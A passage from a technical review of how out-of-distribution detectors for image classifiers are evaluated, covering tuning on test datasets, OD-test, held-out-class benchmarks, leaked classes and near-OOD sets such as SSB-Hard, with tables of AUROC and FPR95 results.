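*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the detector's designers fitted the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by regression on a small sample of ID and OOD images, separately for each OOD dataset.

The tuning sample and the test share no images, so a detector can't succeed by memorizing images, but it can still learn what is peculiar to one dataset. A weight tuned on some images of house numbers will help detect others, even if it doesn't help detect anything else. People who install a detector usually don't know which unfamiliar images it will receive, so they can't tune it this way.

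Liang and colleagues did check whether ODIN's settings carry over between datasets. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet was 7.5% whether they tuned on that set, resized LSUN, iSUN or pure noise. Tuning on cropped LSUN instead doubled this to 14.9%, and tuning on the other sets raised FPR95 on cropped LSUN from 8.1% to 13.8%. MSP missed about 40% of the images in each set, so ODIN kept most of its advantage even with settings tuned on the wrong set.

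Liang and colleagues concluded that the choice of tuning set appears to be unimportant. That is reasonable for these sets, but the resized ones probably all have speckle from faulty resizing, so it isn't surprising that settings tuned on one also work on the others.

### OD-test: adding a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test called OD-test, in which the outliers used for tuning and the outliers used for testing come from different datasets:

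1. Train a model on the training images of a source dataset, which counts as ID. For MSP, this is an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a second dataset as validation outliers. Choose the detector's remaining settings so that it separates these from the source's validation images as well as possible. For MSP, the only setting is the threshold.
3. Pick a third dataset as target outliers, which the detector has never seen. Measure how accurately it separates them from the source's test images, with both groups given equal weight.
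4. Repeat with every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

They used seven image datasets, from MNIST to STL-10 (photographs of 96 × 96 pixels), and two kinds of noise. Six of the datasets could be the source. This gave 46 pairs of a source and an outlier set for the usual test, and 308 triplets for OD-test. The counts imply that four sources had eight possible outlier sets and two had seven:

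$$4\times 8+2\times 7=46\qquad 4\times 8\times 7+2\times 7\times 6=308$$

The simplest method tested was a binary classifier, a network trained to tell the source images from the validation outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets. On a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. In general, testing on the same two datasets overestimated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the validation outliers.

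ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%. An autoencoder, which flags images that it reconstructs badly, was nearly perfect with MNIST as the source and much worse on complex photographs. Comparing an image's pixels with those of the most similar training image did better on average than MSP. Most methods were also much less accurate on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same image size and number of images. Shafaei and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-100.

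These accuracies look worse than the AUROCs in other papers partly because accuracy depends on a threshold. For example, ODIN's tuned FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet was 44.3% with a CIFAR-100 DenseNet. At that threshold, it classifies 95% of ID images and 55.7% of OOD images correctly. Its average accuracy is therefore about 75%, although its AUROC was 90.7%. A threshold chosen on one outlier set can also be wrong for another, even if the detector ranks the images well. OD-test therefore measures how a complete detector performs on unseen outliers, but doesn't separate the loss due to the threshold from the loss due to the ranking.

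*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) repeated this kind of test with AUROC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold. ODIN's results still varied with the tuning set, and the Mahalanobis detector's varied a great deal. No tuning set was best for every test set. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the Mahalanobis detector was best at detecting resized TinyImageNet when tuned on iSUN, resized LSUN or Gaussian noise, but it was better at detecting Fashion-MNIST when tuned on MNIST or notMNIST, which also contain small greyscale pictures.

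Techapanurak and colleagues also noticed that the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images released with ODIN have a black frame two pixels wide, which covers 23% of a 32 × 32 image. Removing the frame lowered ODIN's AUROC on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet from 94.5% to 88.5% for cropped TinyImageNet and from 94.7% to 87.9% for cropped LSUN. MSP's AUROC fell by about four points on each set, so both detectors had benefited from the frame, ODIN slightly more.

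### Measuring how much of a gain belongs to one dataset

In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (October 2026) measured the effect of tuning on the test dataset while keeping everything else the same. They divided the ID images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset t into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fitted each detector under two protocols:

- In the within-dataset protocol, they fitted it on A and $t_a$. This is how researchers tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector.
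- In the hold-out protocol, they fitted it on A and the first halves of all the *other* OOD datasets.

In both cases they tested on B and $t_b$. If w(t) is the AUROC for dataset t under the within-dataset protocol, h(t) is the AUROC under the hold-out protocol and T is the collection of OOD datasets, the average gap, which they call the inflation, is

$$I=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl(w(t)-h(t)\bigr)$$

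The hold-out detector also learns from OOD images, but not from the dataset it is tested on. The inflation therefore comes from learning from that particular dataset rather than from OOD data in general.

For comparison they needed a good score with nothing to tune. Theirs, VarRatio, uses the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_c(x)$ from an image to the average of each class c:

$$S(x)=\log \min_c d_c(x)-\log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

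A familiar image tends to be close to its own class and at very uneven distances from the others, which makes S low. If an image is far from every class, and about equally far from all of them, S is high and the detector labels it OOD.

The ImageNet results below are averages over 11 public classifiers and five OOD datasets. The CIFAR-100 results are averages over six network designs, each trained three times, and six OOD datasets. The features come from the classifier's last hidden layer. The 13 measurements are summaries such as the energy score, the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two largest logits. All figures are AUROCs in percent.

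| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear fit on 13 measurements | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on 13 measurements | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear fit on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
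| Neural network on all features | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features scores 98.91% on the OOD dataset it was tuned on, but 91.65% on an unseen one. That is still 2.5 points better than the untuned score, so learning from OOD images did help, but only about a quarter as much as the first score suggests. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of fit had an AUROC of 94.51% when it had seen the test dataset. When it hadn't, its AUROC was 74.70%, six points worse than the score that used no OOD images.

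The difference is more striking in FPR95. On ImageNet, the linear fit on features missed 5% of OOD images from a dataset it had seen and 35% from one it hadn't. On CIFAR-100, it missed 26% and 80%, compared with 73% for VarRatio. A developer who relied on the within-dataset figure for CIFAR-100 would expect only about a third of the misses that actually occur on unfamiliar images.

### Why access to class identity inflates results

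The gap depended much more on the detector's inputs, in particular whether they showed which classes an image resembled, than on the detector's size. Lee and Kang gave the same 13 measurements to networks with between 13 and about 540,000 parameters. With more parameters, the within-dataset AUROC on ImageNet rose from 92.09% to 93.36%, and the hold-out AUROC fell slightly, from 90.15% to 89.81%. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters memorizes its training examples, therefore doesn't explain the gap well.

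Suppose the OOD dataset consists of plant photographs, which lie unusually close to ImageNet's class "daisy". A detector that is given the distance to each named class can learn that closeness to "daisy" suggests an image is OOD. This rule works on the other half of the plant photographs, but it is useless for photographs of textures, and it makes real daisies more likely to be flagged as OOD. If the detector is given the same distances sorted from smallest to largest, it can't learn the rule, because the sorted list doesn't show which distance belongs to "daisy". It can still learn that an unusually large distance to the nearest class suggests an image is OOD, and many kinds of unfamiliar image are likely to have such a distance.

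Lee and Kang ran this comparison with linear fits. Sorting the distances changed nothing else about the input:

| Distances to the classes | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 92.05 | 88.94 | 86.85 | 80.02 |
| In class order | 98.44 | 90.11 | 92.95 | 76.12 |

For all 17 classifiers, the inflation was larger when the distances were in class order, and on average it was more than twice as large. On ImageNet, the detector with access to class identity was still slightly better on unseen datasets. That ordering reversed under some other ways of fitting, so the experiment doesn't prove that class identity is harmful in itself, only that it makes the within-dataset result much less trustworthy.

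For linear detectors there is also a geometric explanation. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average ID image to the average image of OOD dataset t, after rescaling each direction by how much the data vary in it. A detector fitted on t points along $\Delta_t$ and benefits from its full length. A detector fitted on the other datasets points along their shared direction, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$, and benefits only from the part of $\Delta_t$ that lies along it. The gap in how well the two detectors separate the images is

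$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

For measurements that hide class identity, the average cosine was 0.91, or an angle of about 25 degrees. All the OOD datasets therefore lie in roughly the same direction from the ID data, so a detector fitted on some of them works on the rest. For inputs that reveal class identity, the average cosine was 0.42, or about 65 degrees. The formula assumes that ID and OOD data vary in the same way, which is probably not exactly true, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured gaps across 274 combinations of classifier and input. A developer can compute these predictions from the fitting data alone, without running the hold-out test.

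### When tuning is safe

Researchers today seldom tune a detector separately for every test set. *OpenOOD* designates one OOD dataset for validation, and the usual practice is to choose a setting on it once and then test on everything. Lee and Kang tried this with a detector that has a single constant α:

$$d_{(1)}(x)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

where $d_{(1)}$ is the distance to the nearest class. The inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, which is practically zero. No ImageNet classifier moved by more than 0.28 points in either direction. The validation datasets, OpenImage-O and TinyImageNet, were also among the test sets, so the separation wasn't complete, but that overlap should have increased the inflation if it had any effect.

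This is reassuring for much of the literature, since many detectors have only one or two constants. It may also explain why ODIN's two settings carried over fairly well in Liang and colleagues' own check, while the Mahalanobis detector, which has a weight for every layer, was so sensitive to the tuning set. But Lee and Kang tested only one such constant, and a linear fit with just two weights already inflated results by 0.67 points on ImageNet and 1.69 on CIFAR-100. Tuning the constant also achieved little here, since the result was 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, about the same as VarRatio, which uses the same two quantities and has no constant.

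### Tuning without OOD images

A more cautious approach is to choose every setting from ID data. Hsu and colleagues fixed ODIN's temperature at 1000 and chose the pixel shift that gives ID validation images the highest total score:

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_\varepsilon\sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{in}}^{\mathrm{val}}}S(\tilde x)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is again the shifted image. The shift tends to affect ID images more strongly than OOD images, so a shift that raises ID scores a lot should also widen the gap between ID and OOD scores. The formula doesn't measure this gap, but it gives one value of ε for all OOD datasets. For the Mahalanobis detector, they gave every layer the same weight.

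Generalized ODIN also changes the classifier to counter the closed-set assumption. Suppose the probability that an image is ID *and* shows a dog is 0.09, and the probability that it is ID at all is 0.1. The probability of a dog, given that the image is ID, is then 0.09/0.1 = 90%, which looks confident even though the image has only a 10% chance of being ID. Generalized ODIN therefore computes each logit as a quotient, $f_i(x)=h_i(x)/g(x)$, in the hope that $h_i$ will behave like the 0.09 and $g$ like the 0.1. Its detector score is the largest $h_i$. Training uses only ID images, so nothing forces $h_i$ and $g$ to behave this way.

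The table gives AUROCs for DenseNet classifiers. "ID only" means that the researchers used no OOD images for tuning.

| ID and OOD data | ODIN, tuned on OOD | ODIN, ID only | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD | Mahalanobis, ID only | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, resized TinyImageNet | 98.5% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, resized LSUN | 99.2% | 92.9% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
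| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 95.5% | 89.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100, resized TinyImageNet | 85.2% | 91.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100, resized LSUN | 85.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 93.8% | 85.6% | 97.2% | 89.9% | 95.9% |

Generalized ODIN beats the tuned detectors in every comparison except CIFAR-100 against SVHN. The gaps between the tuned and ID-only versions are less reliable, because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from the Mahalanobis paper, which used separately trained networks. That probably explains why ODIN did better without OOD images in two rows.

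Comparing ODIN with MSP on Hsu and colleagues' own networks is cleaner. Without OOD images for tuning, ODIN had a lower AUROC than MSP on all five sets of photographs from ODIN's original test when CIFAR-10 was ID, and a higher one on all five when CIFAR-100 was ID. At least on CIFAR-10, ODIN's reported advantage seems to have depended on choosing ε with OOD images, although Hsu and colleagues' coarse grid of six possible shifts may also have lowered its AUROC.

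Techapanurak and colleagues designed a similar detector with no detection settings. Its score is the largest cosine similarity between an image's features and the network's weights for any class. It did better than ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector in their version of OD-test, whichever dataset they used to tune the other two. However, the design lowered classification accuracy from 81.0% to 78.5% for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100.

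Tuning without OOD images doesn't fix the problems with the test sets. Both papers rely heavily on the badly resized photographs from ODIN's test. When Hsu and colleagues tested Generalized ODIN on DomainNet, a larger collection that separates new classes from new styles, it no longer beat MSP on images with new classes but no new styles.

### Training on auxiliary outliers

The opposite response is to use far more OOD data, in the hope that a large and varied collection will prepare the detector for outliers it hasn't seen. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, the classifier learns to label ID images as usual and to spread its probability evenly over all K classes when it sees an auxiliary image. Its training loss is

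$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}\left[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{aux}}\left[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),u)\right],\qquad u=\left(\tfrac1K,\dots,\tfrac1K\right)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong probabilities, and λ sets how much the auxiliary images count. The detector score is then MSP.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a perfectly trained network of this kind would compute. Its highest class probability is

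$$p(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)\left[\max_y p(y\mid x,\mathrm{ID})-\tfrac1K\right]+\tfrac1K$$

Here p(ID | x) is the output of an ideal binary classifier that separates ID images from the auxiliary ones. If that probability is 20% and an ordinary ten-class classifier would give its answer a probability of 90%, the score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 26%. Outlier exposure thus combines the ordinary classifier's confidence with the same kind of binary classifier that fell to 68% in OD-test. Its success on new outliers depends on how well the auxiliary images represent them.

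Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages, a large and varied collection of photographs, as the auxiliary data. The table gives FPR95. Both CIFAR datasets came from "Tiny Images", a collection of 80 million small web images.

| ID and OOD data | Ordinary classifier | Outlier exposure | Binary classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new OpenImages photographs | 63.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 47.9% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
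| CIFAR-10, LSUN classrooms | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100, new OpenImages photographs | 80.8% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 75.5% | 47.4% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN classrooms | 78.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | 77.4% | 77.4% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 96.5% |

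Outlier exposure greatly improves detection of classroom images and helps considerably with house numbers, though the network saw neither in training. Auxiliary outliers can therefore be useful well beyond their own dataset. But the gain is small when CIFAR-10 is in-distribution and CIFAR-100 is out-of-distribution, and when the two are swapped, outlier exposure does slightly worse than the ordinary classifier.

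The binary classifier's results suggest why. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images, it also accepts 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images, which is no better than guessing. It probably learned to recognise images from the Tiny Images collection, whatever they show. Similar subjects may account for part of the CIFAR result, but the classifier also accepts 84.2% of images from Tiny Images, which covers a huge range of subjects.

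The advantage may also shrink on larger benchmarks. Lee and Kang report that a 2025 analysis by Wang, Vaze and Han found this. More varied training outliers do help. When Lee and Kang fitted a detector on CIFAR-100 with the class distances in order, its AUROC on an unseen OOD dataset rose from 67.0% with one dataset of outliers to 76.1% with five. The AUROC was still rising with five datasets, but it remained below the 80.8% that VarRatio reached without any outliers.

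## Holding out classes from the same dataset

Held-out-class tests remove most clues about which collection an image came from, because the known and unknown images share the same sources, cropping and compression. The detector then has to rely mostly on what the images show.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) gives an idea of how much a change of image source alone can contribute to detection scores. Balachandran tested two CIFAR-10 classifiers with STL-10 as the OOD set, although every STL-10 class except monkeys is also a CIFAR-10 class. The better of two detectors still reached an AUROC of 77% with one classifier and 80% with the other. If monkeys make up a tenth of the STL-10 images and the detector ranked every one of them correctly, its AUROC on the nine shared classes must have been about 74% and 78%. Most of the apparent success at detecting unfamiliar objects therefore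 came from familiar objects in another dataset.

### Eighty known classes and twenty unknown ones

Liang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, holding out 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes and training a DenseNet on the other 80. The table compares the held-out classes with scene photographs, using the same DenseNet for both. The arrows show the change from MSP to ODIN.

| OOD images | FPR95 | AUROC |
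|---|---|---|
| 20 unseen classes | 84.1% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 84.9% → 45.9% | 77.5% → 91.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 67.1% → 20.9% | 84.6% → 96.2% |

For MSP, the resized scenes and the unseen classes were about equally hard, but ODIN nearly halved the misses on the scenes and not on the unseen classes. The speckle and black frames in the LSUN files may explain part of the difference.

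A random split of CIFAR-100 is a demanding test, because the dataset consists of 20 groups of five related classes. One group contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. For any unseen class, the chance that all four of its relatives are also unseen is

$$\frac{19\cdot 18\cdot 17\cdot 16}{99\cdot 98\cdot 97\cdot 96}\approx 0.1\%$$

Nearly every unseen class therefore has a close relative among the training classes.

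### Ahmed and Courville's benchmark

Ahmed and Courville wanted tests that resemble practical uses. A website that identifies wildlife should send a photograph of an unknown species to an expert instead of labeling it as a known one, and a diagnostic tool should flag a disease that was absent from its training data. Their default test holds out each CIFAR-10 class in turn, and they do the same with STL-10.

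For finer distinctions, they chose five groups of related ImageNet classes, with about 1,300 training images and 50 test images per class. The table gives average precision for the held-out class, averaged over all the classes in the group. The chance level differs between groups, so the "gain" column shows how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score MSP covers:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\mathrm{AP}-\text{chance}}{100\%-\text{chance}}$$

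| Group | Classes | Guessing | MSP | ODIN | Gain of MSP | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% | 31% | 88.2% |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% | 17% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% | 13% | 77.2% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% | 8% | 69.7% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 5% | 68.4% |

The score for hounds is almost three times the chance level and the score for spiders only 1.3 times, although the raw scores look similar. ODIN's lead over MSP is at most three points, using settings that Ahmed and Courville fixed in advance because they assumed no access to OOD examples.

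The gain is smaller for groups where the classifier is less accurate. This makes sense for MSP, because a classifier that is often unsure about known spiders gives many of them low top probabilities, so a low probability is weak evidence of a new spider. Five groups are too few to establish a rule, though.

Ahmed and Courville also tried to improve detection by changing how they trained the CIFAR-10 classifier. When they also trained it to recognise how far an image was rotated, its accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.8% and MSP's average precision from 34.9% to 40.2%. When they instead hid part of the centre of each training image, accuracy rose to 96.3% but average precision fell to 34.4%. They take this as a warning that better accuracy can come with worse detection, but the drop is smaller than the variation between runs. The rotation task helped less on the ImageNet groups, where MSP gained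 0.1 to 1.7 points.

CIFAR-10 is easier than most of these groups, but MSP still scores far below perfect on it. On STL-10, where accuracy was 85.8%, MSP averaged 21.1%, compared with 10% for guessing. The benchmark clearly removes some shortcuts, since the pixel mixture that was nearly perfect on the resized scene sets was barely better than guessing on the CIFAR-10 hold-outs.

### Differences that remain between classes

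The result depends heavily on which class is held out. On CIFAR-10, MSP had an average precision of 49.1% when deer were the unknown class but 14.1% when cars were. A network without a class for cars can probably label them as trucks with high confidence. A network without a class for trucks can likewise confuse them with cars, yet the average precision for trucks was higher, at 27.2%, so similarity between classes doesn't fully explain the differences.

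A researcher who tests only one split could therefore report almost any result in this range. One of the six spiders, *Argiope aurantia*, scored 13.0%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing, so MSP tended to rank it as more familiar than the known spiders. Averaging over every class avoids an arbitrary choice of which one to hold out, but it takes a lot of computing time. The five ImageNet groups contain 43 classes, so three runs per class meant training 129 networks.

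Classes from one dataset can also differ in ways unrelated to the object. Ahmed and Courville noticed that ringneck snakes are often photographed in someone's hands because they are small, and that most race cars are on race tracks. A detector could respond to the hand or the track instead of the new class. The effect on MSP seems to have been small, since it scored 20.2% on ringneck snakes, against 18.6% for all snakes, and 22.5% on race cars, against 21.5% for all cars. Repeated hold-outs limit the influence of any one such difference but can't remove it.

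Some labels also overlap. Ahmed and Courville considered a group of beetles but dropped it because some images of leaf beetles and ladybugs seemed to fit both labels. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) note in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that dressing rooms, beauty salons and closets in Places365 can share lighting, colours and furniture. If dressing rooms are a known class and closets are not, it is debatable how much accepting an image of a closet should count against a detector.

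### An "unknown" class that was in the training data

A class split can also go wrong through a simple mistake. Balachandran tested detectors on scanned documents from a collection called Tobacco, with memos as the unknown class. One detector, which switches off parts of the network at random and measures how its internal features change, had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The network had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference data also contained them, so the test counted it as an error when the detector correctly treated memos as familiar.

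He then removed memos from the data and trained the network again:

| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature changes | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 92.4% |

The mistake made all three detectors look much worse than they were, whereas most faults in second-dataset tests make detectors look better than they are. It changed the ranking only slightly, at the top, but widened the gaps between detectors from 1–3 points to as many as 31.

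Balachandran proposes a check that doesn't require retraining the network. It fits a simple linear classifier on labeled examples to separate the supposedly unknown class from the known ones. If this classifier reaches at least 95% AUROC while detectors fitted only on ID data stay below 65%, the class may have leaked. In controlled tests, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

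He also applied it to 24 standard pairs of image datasets. It flagged only one pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and only with one of two network designs. That pair is hard but has no leak. Second-dataset tests seem largely safe from this mistake, since nobody trains on a separate download by accident.

The check doesn't cover every problem with class splits. Balachandran cites Ascarate and colleagues (2026), who studied splits in which the held-out class overlaps the known classes in the network's features. This overlap can also push scores below chance. Their measure of overlap was no better than guessing at finding Balachandran's leaks, so someone checking a benchmark would need both tests.

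### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Recalcati and colleagues object that removing classes changes the training set, so the test can't evaluate an existing classifier without retraining it. Testing a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100, or the reverse, avoids this problem. The two datasets share a source, Tiny Images, but not their classes, so each can serve as the held-out classes for the other. This is technically a second-dataset test, but the difference in source is much smaller than between CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers.

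Results from *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) show how this pair compares with easier ones, using ResNet-18 classifiers and the standard OpenOOD test sets. The first column of figures gives the AUROC of ASH-P, which sets the smaller values in the network's last hidden layer to zero before computing the energy score. The other two columns give the average energy score without that step, with the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar.

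| Test images | ASH-P, CIFAR-10 classifier | Average score, CIFAR-10 classifier | Average score, CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID test images | – | 9.09 | 11.14 |
| The other CIFAR dataset (near) | 85.8% | 6.37 | 7.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 88.2% | 6.07 | 7.35 |
| Places365 scenes (far) | 88.5% | 6.01 | 7.64 |
| Textures (far) | 89.2% | 6.15 | 7.80 |
| House numbers (far) | 91.3% | 5.81 | 7.39 |
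| MNIST digits (far) | 94.0% | 5.37 | 7.68 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID, the near-OOD sets are harder to detect than the far ones, though Tiny ImageNet is only slightly harder than the scenes. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the difference nearly disappears, and textures and handwritten digits are about as hard to detect as CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. "Near" and "far" describe how similar the images look to people, and the far ones may not be any easier for a detector.

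Progress on these benchmarks has been modest. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the best average AUROC over all six OOD sets was 92.5% for CIFAR-10 and 82.2% for CIFAR-100. MSP reached 89.8% and 78.6% with the same classifiers.

### Large pretrained models

Starting with a better network produced much larger gains. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a pretrained vision transformer to reach an AUROC of about 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, as cited in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Two ordinary networks that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 reached 79.0% and 80.5%.

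But pretraining may already have included the "unknown" classes. Large photo collections such as ImageNet contain many dogs, birds, ships and trucks. If a model learned to recognise trucks before it learned the CIFAR-100 classes, it only has to detect that a truck isn't one of those classes, which is easier than detecting a kind of object it has never encountered.

Balachandran's controlled tests suggest that this could matter a lot. In 20 of them, the network was trained on labelled examples of the "unknown" class, but he left that class out of the detector's reference data. The better of two detectors then had an AUROC between 81% and 100%. These tests are only indirect evidence about pretraining, because the network learned the class in its final training rather than earlier.

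The objection matters only for some uses. Developers often start from pretrained models, so the 96% may be realistic for a photo app that encounters ordinary objects outside its list of classes. It is much weaker evidence that a model would detect a newly discovered species or an unknown disease, which would be missing from the pretraining data too.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee good detection either. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100, Balachandran's better detector reached an AUROC of only 63.5% against CIFAR-10. A linear classifier with access to labels reached 95.3% using the same features. The features therefore contained the necessary information, but detectors fitted only on ID data didn't use it.

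### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

*Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which uses a ready-made hold-out with larger images. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers learn 1,000 classes, but the full collection, ImageNet-21K, has about 21,000. SSB-Hard, the harder of the benchmark's ImageNet sets, draws its unknown classes from those left over, choosing ones close in meaning to the known 1,000. Ordinary classifiers haven't learned these classes, so they can be tested without retraining.

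Guglielmo and Masana tested many detectors on SSB-Hard with a ResNet-50. The table compares some of the detectors' AUROCs with those on iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of nature photographs. SCALE and RAS both adjust the values in the last hidden layer before computing the energy score. SCALE multiplies all the values by a factor that depends on how concentrated they are. RAS, which Guglielmo and Masana proposed, gives the values the same spread as in a typical training image.

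| Detector | SSB-Hard | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 77.2% | 98.0% |
| MSP | 72.1% | 88.4% |
| Energy | 72.1% | 90.6% |
| RAS | 71.0% | 95.2% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 89.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.6% | 86.4% |

SCALE is nearly perfect on iNaturalist, the easier set, but only five points better than MSP on SSB-Hard. RAS improves the energy score by 4.6 points on iNaturalist but makes it about one point worse on SSB-Hard. These results give a developer who cares about unfamiliar classes close to the known ones no reason to prefer RAS to plain energy.

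### Generated images and a defence of the usual tests

Mukhoti and colleagues avoid the choice of classes altogether by generating near-OOD images. They train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They add two goals for the generator. Its images should look similar to the training images, according to a standard measure of visual similarity, and several classifiers trained on the known classes should disagree about them. For T classifiers with predictions $p_t$ and average prediction $\bar p$, the disagreement is

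$$\mathrm{MI}(x)=H[\bar p(y\mid x)]-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H[p_t(y\mid x)]$$

where H is entropy. If one classifier is certain that an image shows a dog and another is certain that it shows a cat, the average is split evenly and MI is high, at about 0.69. If both are undecided between dog and cat, MI is zero. Mukhoti and colleagues keep only images with a moderately high value.

The generated images are hard to detect. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 detected them with an AUROC of 56.4%, against 79.0% for CIFAR-10 and 81.0% for house numbers. However, the generated images often consist of patches of known objects in a strange arrangement, so it isn't obvious that they stand in for a real new class. Mukhoti and colleagues reply that an OOD image needn't show a real object as long as it has the right properties. In support, they found that training a ResNet-50 with these images as auxiliary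 outliers raised its AUROC for detecting Tiny ImageNet from 79.5% to 84.4%.

They also found that models which did well on the generated images broadly did well on conventional tests. For four vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the order was the same on the generated images as on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of other classes:

| Vision transformer | ImageNet-O | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
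| Large, 16-pixel patches | 90.7% | 82.7% |
| Large, 32-pixel patches | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 88.1% | 79.7% |
| Base, 32-pixel patches | 83.0% | 75.4% |

This partly supports conventional tests, because someone who only wants to pick the best model could use either kind. But Mukhoti and colleagues assume that conventional tests reflect performance in practice, and use the agreement to justify their generated images, so the agreement can't also prove that assumption. The results might agree only because larger and more accurate networks do better on both kinds of test.

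They also mostly compare networks, and rankings of detector scores on a single network are less stable. In Guglielmo and Masana's results, SCALE ranked first and nearest neighbours last of the six detector scores on both sets, but RAS fell from second on iNaturalist to fourth on SSB-Hard. Even when the ranking stays the same, the size of an improvement may change. ODIN's gain was large on cropped LSUN but tiny on unseen CIFAR-100 classes.

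## ImageNet against other photo collections: test images that contain known classes

Most OOD detection tests of ImageNet classifiers use other photo collections as OOD data. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, cover so many everyday things that ordinary photographs often show at least one. Contamination is a much larger problem than for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easier to avoid.

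### The four-dataset test

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, built the test that later papers adopted for ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-1K is the ID dataset, and there are four OOD sets:

- **iNaturalist:** 10,000 photographs of 110 kinds of plant
- **SUN:** 10,000 photographs of 50 kinds of scene
- **Places:** 10,000 photographs of 50 kinds of scene from Places365
- **Textures:** 5,640 images of patterns, such as stripes and honeycombs

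Huang and Li chose the plants and scenes by hand to find classes that ImageNet-1K doesn't have. They took only nature-related scenes from SUN, such as forests and icebergs, because SUN and ImageNet share some classes. They used all of Textures. The two scene sets share 38 of their 50 class names, so they are close to being one test counted twice.

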